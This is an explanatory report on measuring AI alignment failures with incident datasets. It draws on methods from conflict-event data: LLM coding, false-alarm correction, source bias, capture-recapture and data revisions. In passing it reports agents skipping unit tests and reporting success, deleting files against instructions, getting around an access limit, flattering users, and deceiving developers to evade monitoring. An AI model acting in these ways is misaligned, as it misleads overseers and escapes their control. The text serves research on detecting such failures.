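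Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that further training of a language model mostly strengthens the labels' original meanings. They attached each definition to a different label and checked whether the model followed the label's original meaning or its new definition. On US protests, a model with 7 billion parameters followed the original meaning for 56 percent of documents and the new definition for 11 percent. In a smaller test, a model with 70 billion parameters followed the original meaning for 57 percent and the new definition for 24.5 percent. Further training raised agreement with the original meanings in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but raised agreement with the new definitions in only one. A model trained on a project's earlier records may therefore keep applying the earlier rules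 after the project revises its codebook.

Examples in the prompt had a stronger effect than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model new definitions for Pakistan but left the old labels on the examples, the model scored 0.37 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.74.

Better-written codebooks improve language models' coding. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a codebook in which announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest and ending one is a concession. The models' average F1 score rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries then changed 21.2 percent of the answers, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed because accuracy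 only moved from 61.9 to 62.5 percent. An older system with a decision tree built for this codebook scored 0.824, well above any of the language models.

Swapped labels may be an unfair test, since people might also make mistakes if a codebook called assassinations "riots", and He and colleagues didn't give human coders the same test. None of the three studies used the strongest commercial models, which probably follow written rules better. But the tests are cheap enough for any project to run on the model it plans to use.

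When a language model codes alignment failures, it may rely on the strong everyday meaning of a word such as "deception" instead of the codebook's definition. Suppose a codebook reserves "deception" for false statements that a log contradicts. A model might still apply it to every article that says an agent lied. A project could test for this by renaming the category "F7" and counting how many answers change, or by giving the model the same article with and without the log.

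Human coders tend to ask what a rule means, as Halterman and Keith point out in their paper on protests. A new coder might ask whether labour strikes count as protests, and the researchers then have to decide. A model will usually return a plausible label without asking, so a gap in the codebook can go unnoticed.

### How the MIT tracker codes AIID's records

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has used a language model to classify 1,600 of AIID's incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method, which calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarizes the reports, identifies the harms, and assigns the type of risk and its cause. In the second, it rates the severity of harm in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss.

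The second call includes only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to wrong ratings. This should keep a journalist's alarmed tone from affecting the severity score. But any harm the first call misses or misdescribes will also be missing or wrong in the second.

The tool stores a short justification for every decision, and Mylius writes that these usually make errors understandable. They help find misread sentences, but they are weak evidence of why the model chose a label. Muki and Owolabi found that models which changed their answers after small changes in wording often gave untrustworthy explanations for the new answers (*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, 2026).

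The published validation is limited. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and he advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a pilot that compared the model with an expert consensus on ten incidents, including at least one from each of seven risk domains. Ten incidents are enough to find confusing categories but far too few to measure accuracy. Even if the model matched the experts on all ten, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Measuring an error rate of about 20 percent to within 5 points would require roughly 250 randomly chosen incidents.

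### Linking new reports to known incidents

Software can also help decide whether a new report belongs to an incident already in the database, a task AIID's editors have done by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 815 AIID incidents with 3,805 reports. A small neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Their program then ranks the known incidents by how close their numbers are to those of the new report.

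The program ranked the correct incident in its top three for 98.2 percent of test reports when it used titles and descriptions, and for 77.2 percent when it used titles alone. A standard word-matching method did so for 58.4 percent. In a separate test, the researchers trained the network on reports in the order they had arrived, and the top-three score varied between 88 and 95 percent. This range is probably closer to what editors would see in practice.

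But the program only ranks existing incidents, so it can't identify a report of a new one. Every incident has a first report, so with 815 incidents among 3,805 reports, about one report in five was the first of its incident. The 98.2 percent doesn't apply to these first reports. An editor who trusted the top suggestion would merge each of them into an older incident and undercount incidents. The program works well for finding candidates, but someone still has to decide whether any of them is a match.

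### Rare cases and false alarms

Sorting AIID's records is fairly easy because editors have already selected them. Searching raw posts on X for alignment failures, as the Loss of Control Observatory does, is much harder because true cases are very rare.

Suppose 0.5 percent of 100,000 posts describe true cases, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those cases (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99.5 percent of the other posts (its specificity).

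| | True cases | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 498 | 948 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,002 | 99,052 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 948 flagged posts, 450 (47 percent) are true cases. Catching every true case would raise that share to just 50 percent, whereas a specificity of 99.95 percent would raise it to 90 percent. The program that King and Lowe tested had a sensitivity of 93 percent and a specificity of 23 percent. It would have flagged about 77,000 of these posts, of which 465 were true cases.

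If the error rates are known, one can work backwards from the flagged share to the true share. The flagged posts consist of the true cases that the classifier catches and the other posts that it wrongly flags:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

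In this example, the formula gives (0.00948 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.5 percent, which is correct. It corrects only the total and can't be used to identify which posts were wrongly flagged.

It becomes unreliable when the classifier is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. For King and Lowe's program, the denominator would be 0.16, so any error in the observed share would grow about sixfold.

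A more common problem is that researchers don't know the specificity precisely enough. Suppose they hand-code 1,000 irrelevant posts and find that the classifier flagged five. Their estimate is 99.5 percent, but the plausible range runs from about 98.8 to 99.8 percent. At the top of that range, the corrected share is more than 0.8 percent, and at the bottom it is negative, which is impossible. To know the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, they would have to check about 20,000 irrelevant posts.

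The error rates can also change over time. Suppose that in the second year people post more jokes and invented conversations about rogue agents, and specificity falls to 99 percent. The number of true cases stays at 500, but the classifier flags 1,445 posts instead of 948. Someone who applied the formula with the first year's specificity would estimate the true share at 1.06 percent and wrongly report that failures had doubled.

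### Correcting the count with a hand-coded sample

The remedy is to check a new random sample by hand each year. Suppose people code 400 randomly chosen flagged posts in each of the two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 948 | 1,445 |
| Flagged posts coded by hand | 400 | 400 |
| True cases among those 400 | 190 | 125 |
| Estimated true cases among all flagged posts | 450 | 452 |

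The apparent increase has disappeared. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, coders also have to read a random sample of the posts it didn't flag and apply the share of missed cases in that sample to all the unflagged posts.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, turned this idea into a general method called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, posts that nobody checked keep the model's label (1 for a true case and 0 otherwise), and each hand-coded post gets a corrected value:

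**corrected value = model's label + (hand label − model's label) / chance of being selected**

A missed case that had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected for checking gets a corrected value of 0 + 1/0.02, or 50. A checked false alarm gets a negative value that offsets the false alarms nobody checked. Researchers then use the corrected values instead of the labels to calculate totals or compare groups.

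The method is especially useful for comparisons, because a model can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about one group than another. If it mistakes jokes for failures more often in posts about coding agents than in other posts, those agents will look less safe than they are. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90 percent accurate, yet the uncorrected 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

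The corrected intervals are valid in large samples however poor the model's labels are, and better labels make them narrower. But every document must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for checking. Checking only the cases that look doubtful doesn't meet this condition, and neither does using last year's sample to correct this year's posts.

The method also assumes that the hand-coded labels are right. When Halterman and Keith reviewed samples from their three datasets for *Codebook LLMs*, they judged 4 to 10 percent of the original human labels to be wrong. In their paper on protests, they show with simulations that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction removes the bias caused by an incomplete codebook. If the rules don't say whether staged demonstrations count as failures, the correction will only bring the model's count closer to one based on whatever the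 human coders assumed.

### Changing models, and models that agree

A new model or prompt has its own sensitivity and specificity, so switching to one can cause a jump in the data even when the real rate of incidents has not changed. Mylius's tool called "the latest version" of Claude Sonnet, so the model doing the coding could change whenever Anthropic released a new version. The OECD says that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, writes AIM's summaries and fills in fields such as severity. Replacing that model would change how all of these fields are coded at once, as if UCDP had replaced all its coders on the same day.

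Projects should record the exact model version, the prompt and the order of the codebook's entries with every row. Before switching models, they can run the old and new ones on the same few months of reports, check a random sample by hand, and use the results to decide whether to recode older records. Comparing only the models' accuracy isn't enough, because in a study by He and colleagues a fifth of the answers changed while accuracy stayed almost the same.

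Keeping only the cases that two models both flag would be a very good safeguard if their errors were independent. In the example with 100,000 posts, two such classifiers would both flag 405 true cases and only two or three irrelevant posts. But if half of each model's false alarms were posts that the other also flagged, such as convincing jokes, both would flag about 249 irrelevant posts, and only 62 percent of the cases kept would be true.

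Language models share some biases. Muki and Owolabi gave four open models ACLED's short descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to choose the event type. The models tended to mislabel battles between armed groups as violence against civilians. One model, Gemma, did this for up to 18 percent of battles and never made the opposite mistake. Two of these models may therefore agree that an event was an attack on civilians and both be wrong.

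The OECD's voting rule has a similar weakness. AIM gives an event the most common label among its articles, which helps if the software makes unrelated mistakes about different articles. But newspapers often reprint the same agency story, so ten matching labels may reflect a single misreading.

Some of the hand-coding should go to cases on which two models agree, including those that neither model flagged. Many projects would naturally have people check only the cases on which the models disagree. This saves time, but the cases on which they agree then have no chance of being checked, so shared errors stay in the data and Egami's correction no longer works.

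## Which incidents get reported, and how many are missed

People and software can't code a failure that nobody reported, however carefully they work. Sociologists who study protest divide source bias into selection bias, which affects which events sources cover, and description bias, which affects how accurately they describe them. For example, if an AI agent deletes a folder, the problem is selection bias when nobody writes about it and description bias when a newspaper writes that the agent wiped a whole company's files. Coders can catch some description errors by comparing several reports of one incident, but they have no reports to compare when an incident wasn't covered.

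### Protests that newspapers leave out

To measure which events a newspaper covers, researchers need a record of events that doesn't depend on that newspaper. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, reviewed studies that had such a record. In those studies, newspapers covered nearly half of the events in four Swiss cities and in Madison, Wisconsin, and a much smaller share in Washington, D.C., and Minsk.

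Newspapers were more likely to cover a protest that was large, violent or close to the newsroom. Coverage was also more likely if police or counterdemonstrators were present, if an organization was behind the event, or if there was sound equipment. Factors outside the protest also made coverage more likely, such as a wire service in the city or legislators fighting over the same issue.

Earl and colleagues point out that even a 5 percent sample would cause no problem if it were representative. If every AI failure had the same 5 percent chance of entering a dataset, the mix of failures and their growth would come out about right, and only the total would be wrong. But the chances are rarely equal. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, collected reports of civil disorders in 1968 and 1969 from newspapers across the United States and checked which ones The New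 York Times and The Washington Post had covered. Together, the two papers covered fewer than half of these disorders, and their choices depended on how intense a disorder was, how far away it was and how many people lived in the city, among other things. Disorders that no newspaper covered are missing from this comparison, so the true share was probably even lower.

Newspapers are more reliable in how they describe events than in which events they cover. Earl and colleagues found that they mostly get the "hard news" right, meaning who did what, when and where, and that their main fault is leaving out details. Journalists' impressions and inferences are less reliable. The same is probably true of reports on AI incidents, so an article is more likely to be right that an agent deleted a database than about why it did. But few journalists see the deletion themselves. They usually rely on the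 user or the company, and Earl and colleagues warn that errors are especially likely when sources have a stake in the story.

Earl and colleagues still defend newspaper data by comparing the 78 percent of rallies that newspapers covered in one study with the response rates of national surveys. The comparison is a little generous, because survey researchers know whom they failed to reach, while people building an incident dataset have no list of the incidents they missed.

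### Afghan attacks in the news and in military records

Such a list occasionally exists for a war zone. Coalition forces in Afghanistan kept an internal log of attacks, which researchers could use after WikiLeaks published a copy. Soldiers usually took locations from GPS receivers, and they had less reason to distort a log that was never meant for the public. Political scientist Nils Weidmann has compared these records with several datasets based on news reports.

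*The higher the better?* (Weidmann 2013) compares two datasets of deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in 2008 and 2009. ACLED contained 2,568 clashes and the military log contained 3,559. Weidmann divided the country and the two years into units and checked whether both datasets had violence in the same units.

| Unit | Number of units | Correlation between the datasets |
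|---|---|---|
| Province and month | 816 | 0.68 |
| District and week | 41,392 | 0.29 |
| Square of about 20 km and three days | 546,507 | 0.15 |

The military log and ACLED agree fairly well when events are counted by province and month. The log had deadly clashes in 503 province-months, and ACLED had them in 429 of those. But more than half of the district-weeks with violence in either dataset had none in the other. These comparisons use the same events, so broad totals can match well even when individual events match poorly. Similarly, a count of AI failures by industry and year may be usable when a count by model and week is not.

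Part of the mismatch arises because sources describe the same event differently. On the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann describes a comparison of 1,077 deadly events found in both the military log and a preliminary version of UCDP's data built only from news. The two recorded locations were within 15 kilometres of each other in only about half of the cases. Errors were larger in thinly populated areas, and larger for shootings than for roadside bombs, probably because fewer people were there to see what happened. Casualty figures agreed in about half of the cases, and where they differed, the media did not generally exaggerate or play down the numbers.

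*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) examines how selective reporting can distort findings about violence. Mobile phones help witnesses reach journalists, so researchers who find more reported insurgent violence in places with coverage may mistake better reporting for evidence that phones help insurgents organize. Suppose there are 100 attacks in an area with coverage and 100 in an area without it, and journalists report 60 of the first and 30 of the second. Phones would appear to double the violence, even though both areas had the same number of attacks.

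Weidmann took a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and coded which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to appear. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when Weidmann used only the reported attacks, but the effect disappeared when he used the full military data.

Weidmann also proposes a check for researchers who have no military records. Journalists will report an attack that kills 20 people whether or not anyone nearby has a phone, so an effect that shrinks as attacks become deadlier may well come from reporting. The effect shrank this way in data from Pierskalla and Hollenbach's study of Africa. Weidmann (2016) concluded that the pattern is consistent with reporting bias causing much of their result, a conclusion they have disputed.

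AI agents similarly differ in how likely the people around them are to report failures. People who use coding agents tend to read logs, post on X and know what to call a failure, whereas people whose employer runs a payroll agent may never learn that it exists. A dataset would therefore contain more failures of coding agents even if both kinds failed equally often. Journalists' contacts also affect what gets reported. *Unreported Realities*, a critique of media-based data, cites work on how foreign correspondents' relationships with local fixers affect which places and people they can reach. It argues that researchers keep using media-based data without the proper caveats.

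### Fixed sources or changing ones

Every project has to decide whether to use the same sources each year. Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan built the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD) from keyword searches of two newswires, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, according to the Korbel School at the University of Denver. In the terms of use on the Strauss Center's *Social Conflict Analysis Database* page, the team claims only to represent conflict accurately as those two agencies reported it, not to include every event.

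The case for a fixed list is that its biases should stay steadier. If two newswires miss 80 percent of protests every year, a doubling in their count still means that protests doubled. Other researchers can also repeat the search. Researchers disagree about how steady the biases are. In the studies that Earl and colleagues reviewed, the biases of national newspapers were mostly stable, but those of some local papers shifted within three years.

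UCDP's coders deliberately change their sources. Högbladh argues that a fixed list of sources would produce "a very poor convenience sample", because news agencies open and close field offices, and the BBC restructured its monitoring service in the early 2010s. Gaps in the data would then reflect these organizations' decisions. The coders try to list every conflict each year, and where global news coverage is thin, they add local media, reports by aid groups or the findings of truth commissions.

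ACLED's researchers draw up a separate source list for each country. According to ACLED's *FAQs* (2023), adding sources doesn't by itself make data more reliable, because each source has its own bias and adding similar sources amplifies it. The researchers prefer local media and local monitoring groups, which cover small events that foreign correspondents ignore. They use Telegram reports about the Islamic State in Iraq, but not in Burkina Faso, where the group has a limited presence.

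A dataset can show a rise in failures that did not happen, whether the project keeps the same sources or adds new ones. Suppose AI agents fail 1,000 times in each of two years. One project reads the same ten newspapers throughout and finds 50 failures in the first year. Two of the papers then hire reporters to cover AI, and the project finds 80 in the second year. Another project also finds 50 in the first year, then adds a forum for software developers and finds 80 in the second. Both projects would report a 60 percent rise, though the number of failures stayed the same.

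The project that added the forum can repair its series by also searching the forum's posts from the first year, if the forum existed then and those posts survive. ACLED's researchers do the same with new sources to avoid an artificial spike. The project with the fixed list has no comparable remedy, because it can't recover the stories that additional reporters would have written the year before.

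UCDP's coders make extra searches for conflicts that are a few deaths short of the threshold for being active. This is a sensible way to avoid missing active conflicts, but it also gives a conflict with 23 known deaths a better chance of reaching the threshold than one with 10 known deaths and a higher true toll. Similarly, an AI project that searched harder whenever a product was one incident short of an alarm level would set off more alarms for the same number of failures.

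For AI incidents, it makes sense to search widely and mark every incident that a fixed core of sources would have supplied on its own. Counts from the core give a steadier trend, and the full dataset gives a better picture of what goes wrong. ACLED has a field for how local an event's sources were, but it records only the two most local levels. If national, regional and international media all covered an event, the field reads "National-Regional", so users can't tell from it whether international media covered the event. An AI project should record every source separately.

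### Six filters between a failure and a row

The steps between Yue's inbox and a dataset amount to six filters, and an alignment failure can stop at any of them:

| Filter | What has to happen | Alignment failures that stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something went wrong | An agent skips a test and reports success |
| Attribution | Someone traces the problem to the AI system | An agent removes files against instructions, and the user blames a syncing error |
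| Recording | Someone writes it down or saves the log | A user restores the files and carries on; the log expires after 30 days |
| Disclosure | Someone tells the public | A company's internal agent gets around an access limit, and engineers fix it quietly |
| Capture | The dataset's makers find the report | A user describes the failure in Korean on a small forum |
| Scope | The incident passes the inclusion rule | An automatic monitor blocks the agent before it does harm |

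The least visible failures go unreported because nobody notices them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent cheated by skipping unit tests, which are small checks that code works. The cheating was evident in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but someone who saw only a message that the task was finished might have missed it.

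Datasets are also less likely to include the failures that safety researchers most want to count, which are those that an agent hides well. The number of recorded deceptions could therefore fall because agents have become better at deceiving people.

AI failures go unreported when users attribute them to ordinary software bugs. Even developers can struggle to identify the cause of a failure. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI, which suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial. A user whose calendar entries vanish has far less information to work with. Users also sometimes mistake an ordinary software bug for a scheming AI, which adds false entries to incident datasets.

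What gets recorded also determines what evidence coders will have about an incident's cause. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can request them.

Failures inside companies mostly go undisclosed. A company that uses agents on its own code or accounts may detect a failure, trace it and write a thorough internal report, but it has little reason to publish that report. Atherton and McGregor list harms inside private organizations among those that AIID probably underrepresents, along with harms to marginalized groups and harms that occur through routine administration. They expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, partly because editors can find these reports more easily at the capture stage.

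Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose a failure such as a deleted database has a 70 percent chance of passing each of the six filters. About 12 percent of such failures then enter the dataset. If a less noticeable failure has half that chance at every filter, only about 0.2 percent enter, which is 1/64 of the share. Dataset makers control only the capture and scope filters, so better searching and a better codebook cannot recover failures that were filtered out earlier.

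### News, posts and developers' own reports

Different sources lose different failures:

| Source | What it covers best | What it tends to miss | Evidence about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Dramatic harm, well-known companies, court cases | Slow or diffuse harm; events outside the English-language press | Usually second-hand |
| Social media posts | Small failures of products that people use themselves | Failures inside companies; people who don't post | Sometimes screenshots or logs, which are easy to fake |
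| Developers' system cards | Behaviour in tests and in the developer's own use | Most failures at customers; anything the developer didn't look for | Full transcripts exist, but readers often get a summary |
| Mandatory reports | Severe incidents that a company would rather keep quiet | Everything below the legal threshold | Potentially good, but mostly confidential |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in news-based AI databases toward sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Social media posts can fill some of the gap, but they are biased too. ACLED's researchers found that new media report more violence in cities, where more users live. The researchers rely on accounts they have vetted instead of collecting posts in bulk. Atherton and McGregor rank a first-hand post last among acceptable sources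 for a new AIID entry, after official documents, independent reporting and specialist or local outlets. They accept one when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it.

System cards are documents that developers publish about a model, usually at its release, with the results of their tests. They are one of the few public sources on what happens inside a developer. ACLED's researchers use reports from armed groups for a similar reason, since the groups often describe small clashes in places no journalist can enter. But the researchers treat the groups' death tolls with suspicion and look for other sources on any large or unusual claim. Atherton and McGregor advise similar caution about institutions, which can be authoritative on what they did but protective of themselves when describing who was responsible.

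A dataset built from system cards would also make developers that disclose more look worse. For example, most of the cases that METR took from public documents came from Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's models could misbehave more often, but Anthropic could equally be looking harder or publishing more. A developer that stopped publishing such cases would appear to have improved.

A single disclosure can also dominate an estimate of how many cases occurred. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had sought support. They found two incidents for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests. The other three combine many cases and probably account for most of the range, and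 one of them rests on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Without that statement, the estimate could have been far lower even if the same conversations had taken place.

### What the law requires companies to report

Laws can force disclosure of some incidents, at least to a regulator. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed AI-specific reporting requirements as of May 2026, and New York's don't take effect until 2027.

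| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
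| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish reports |

The EU is phasing in its duties, starting with those for general-purpose models in August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027, so the public should learn something about the totals but not about individual cases.

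One category in SB 53 comes close to describing alignment failure. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That threshold is very high, and the incidents involving Summer Yue's emails and Jason Lemkin's database, as well as the attack on Scott Shambaugh, all fall far below it.

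The EU's rules cover many more companies, but Mengesha and colleagues criticize the definition of a "serious incident" for excluding harms that most people would consider serious. The reports also go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine them. These laws will therefore add little to a dataset of alignment failures for now. They might still prompt companies to keep better records, some of which could become public through courts or investigations.

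### Estimating how many are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell explain the classic solution, capture–recapture. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. Later they catch fish again and count how many have tags. If most of the second catch is tagged, the pond can't hold many more fish than they have already caught, and if hardly any are, it must hold a lot more.

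Mark and recapture, which estimates a fish population from the overlap between two catches, can also estimate the number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* announces a 2015 article in which Hendrix and Salehyan propose using this method to estimate the true number of conflict events. The method suits SCAD well because the dataset draws on two newswires, so the events that both agencies covered provide the overlap.

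Suppose list A has 120 AI incidents, list B has 90, and 45 are on both. List B has 45 of list A's 120, or 37.5 percent. If it also has 37.5 percent of all incidents, the total is 90 / 0.375, or 240. This simple estimate tends to be slightly off when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

**estimated total = (number on A + 1) × (number on B + 1) / (number on both + 1) − 1**

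The estimated total is 121 × 91 / 46 − 1, or about 238 incidents. The two lists together contain 165 different incidents, so about 73 are missing from both. Even if every assumption holds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total is roughly 200 to 276 from chance alone.

The assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates rarely hold. HRDAG (2015) names two standard ones. The lists must be independent, meaning an incident on one is no more or less likely to be on the other, and every incident must have the same chance of being on a given list. In practice, lists often draw on the same news reports. Suppose there are 240 incidents and list A has 120 of them. List B's editors find 60 on their own, half of which are also on A, and then copy another 30 from A. List B now has 90 incidents, 60 of which are also on A, so the estimate drops to about 180. The two lists have 150 different incidents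 between them, so about 30 seem to be missing when the real number is 90.

In the extreme case, one list is a subset of the other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a subset of AIID, so using these two would give an estimate equal to AIID's count, as if no incidents were missing. AIID and the OECD's AIM are a better pair, but both rely heavily on the news, and a story that many outlets reprint is likely to reach both. Their overlap would probably be too large, which would make the estimate too low.

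Other errors push the estimate up. Lists drawn from different sources, such as English-language newspapers and Korean forums, overlap less than independent lists would. Missed matches between lists have the same effect. If coders overlooked nine of the 45 incidents that lists A and B share, the estimate would rise from 238 to about 297. Matching AIID with AIM would be especially difficult because the two divide incidents differently.

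With three or more lists, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between them. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, did this with records from the UN migration agency's Missing Migrants Project. They sorted the sources for each deadly incident into four lists: international organizations, governments, nongovernmental groups and media. Their model allows the lists to depend on each other and the chance of a report to vary with the number of deaths and over time.

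The project recorded 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman estimate that there were between 2,200 and 2,591, so the records include 60 to 71 percent of them. The records include a larger share of the deaths, 66 to 85 percent, because the missing incidents tend to have fewer deaths.

One team compiled all four lists, which Zens and Sigman acknowledge is a central weakness. If the team learned of a shipwreck from the UN and didn't record that a newspaper had also covered it, the lists would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high. The problem is worse in AIID because its editors don't try to attach every source. Researchers could sort its reports into lists of news, social media posts, official documents and developers' statements, but Yue's incident would appear only on the news list because its entry leaves out her own post.

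Adding more lists can't help count failures that have no chance of being on any of them. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment failures in a year, and nobody notices 800 of them. Of the other 200, list A has 100, list B has 80, and 40 are on both. The estimate from the overlap is about 199, which is close to the number of failures that someone noticed but leaves out the other 800. More reports of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without moving the estimate any closer to 1,000. To find the rest, people would have to read the logs of randomly chosen agent sessions, including sessions that nobody had complained about.

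## Revising the codebook and the data

An incident dataset keeps changing after its makers have published it. Editors learn more about old incidents, fix mistakes, rewrite the codebook and find new places to search. All of this can alter the count for a past year, so a rise in AI failures that appears in a March download may have vanished by June. The effect on a trend line depends on the kind of change:

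| Change | Invented example | Usual effect on the trend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts about old events | A lawsuit in 2027 reveals a deletion from 2025 | Recent years look too low, then fill up | Compare years at the same age |
| Corrected errors | Two rows turn out to describe one incident | Lower counts in whichever years someone checked | Check all years equally hard |
| New rules | The codebook starts to admit near harm | A jump when the rule takes effect | Apply both rules to the same year |
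| New sources or staff | The project starts to search a software forum | A jump with no trace in the inclusion rule | Run the old and new methods side by side |

Incidents added late can create a false trend. Suppose a project eventually records 200 incidents for every year, with 120 recorded by the following January, 60 more over the next twelve months and the last 20 in the year after that. In January 2027, its table shows 200 incidents for 2024, 180 for 2025 and 120 for 2026. AI failures seem to have fallen by 40 percent in two years, though the yearly number hasn't changed. If researchers instead compare each year's count as it stood the following January, they get 120 every time. This comparison requires a saved copy of the data from each January, and it works only if the editors kept up the same pace each year.

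### Provisional events and lasting numbers

To deal with late information, UCDP's coders release provisional events every month in addition to the yearly dataset. These "candidates" include events that don't yet fully meet UCDP's definition but probably will once more information arrives (Högbladh 2026, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*). A status field marks each event as clear or gives the reason for doubt, such as the death toll, the identity of the two sides or a biased source.

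Some candidate events never reach the yearly release, and other events first appear there. Högbladh doesn't say how many, but users can count them by matching event numbers between the monthly files and the yearly release. A candidate may disappear because the coders decided it didn't qualify, or because it was valid but its two sides have never reached UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths in a year, which applies only to the yearly data. Users should separate these cases, because counting both as errors would make the early data look worse than they are. Adding up the monthly files would also count some events twice, since an event that starts in January and ends in February appears in both months' files.

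AI incident datasets could borrow the status field. When an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a coder could have published the case immediately with the status "check cause", then cleared that status after the operator came forward.

Comparing releases like this requires event numbers that never change. In UCDP GED, the same number has identified the same event since version 1.9, according to Högbladh. The dataset also has a second identifier, built from the country, year, type of violence, dyad and a sequence number. This one can change when coders update an event, so Högbladh tells users to rely only on the first. An AI project can avoid this problem by using numbers that contain no information about the incident. An identifier such as "2026-deletion-014" would have to change if a log later showed that the deletion took place in December 2025.

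UCDP replaced its numbers for actors, dyads and conflicts in version 17.1 because, under the old scheme, a conflict between two rebel groups could share a number with a war against a government. It published tables for converting between the old and new numbers. Only some of the outside datasets that build on UCDP's have switched, so a researcher who joins two files without checking the versions may attach facts to the wrong conflict.

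UCDP's coders record an article's publisher, date and headline rather than the number a news database assigns to it, because they have seen those numbers change several times. For many AI incidents, a project also needs its own copy of the text, since the main evidence is often a post that its writer can delete.

### Rechecking two centuries of disputes

A dataset can still contain many errors after researchers have used it for decades. One example is the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data, which record cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. The Correlates of War project, which hosts the data, has long corrected them when users report problems. For version 3.10, in 2007, its staff looked into reports about nearly 150 disputes and changed 74, according to Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*. Most of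 the other reports came from people who had misread the coding rules. The project published a list of the changes and a list of the cases it had reviewed and left alone, which saves later users from raising the same complaints.

A systematic check found far more. In 2016, Gibler, Miller and Little reported in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001* on a five-year attempt to reproduce the original coding. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, over 10 percent of the dataset, because they could find no militarized incident or because the dispute already appeared elsewhere. They could find no trace of 19 cases in the historical record. They proposed major changes to 234 of the remaining disputes, such as a different year, death toll or set of participants, and minor changes to 1,009. Together, the drops and changes affect around 60 percent of the disputes.

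Gibler and colleagues found that the errors shouldn't affect what researchers believe about why disputes begin. But when they repeated three studies of how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether the target responds with force, the results changed substantially, and some conclusions reversed. Studies of duration and escalation depend on end dates and death tolls, which matter much less when the question is only whether two countries had a dispute. Likewise, a yearly count of AI incidents may still be accurate despite errors that would invalidate a study of how long agents' failures went unnoticed.

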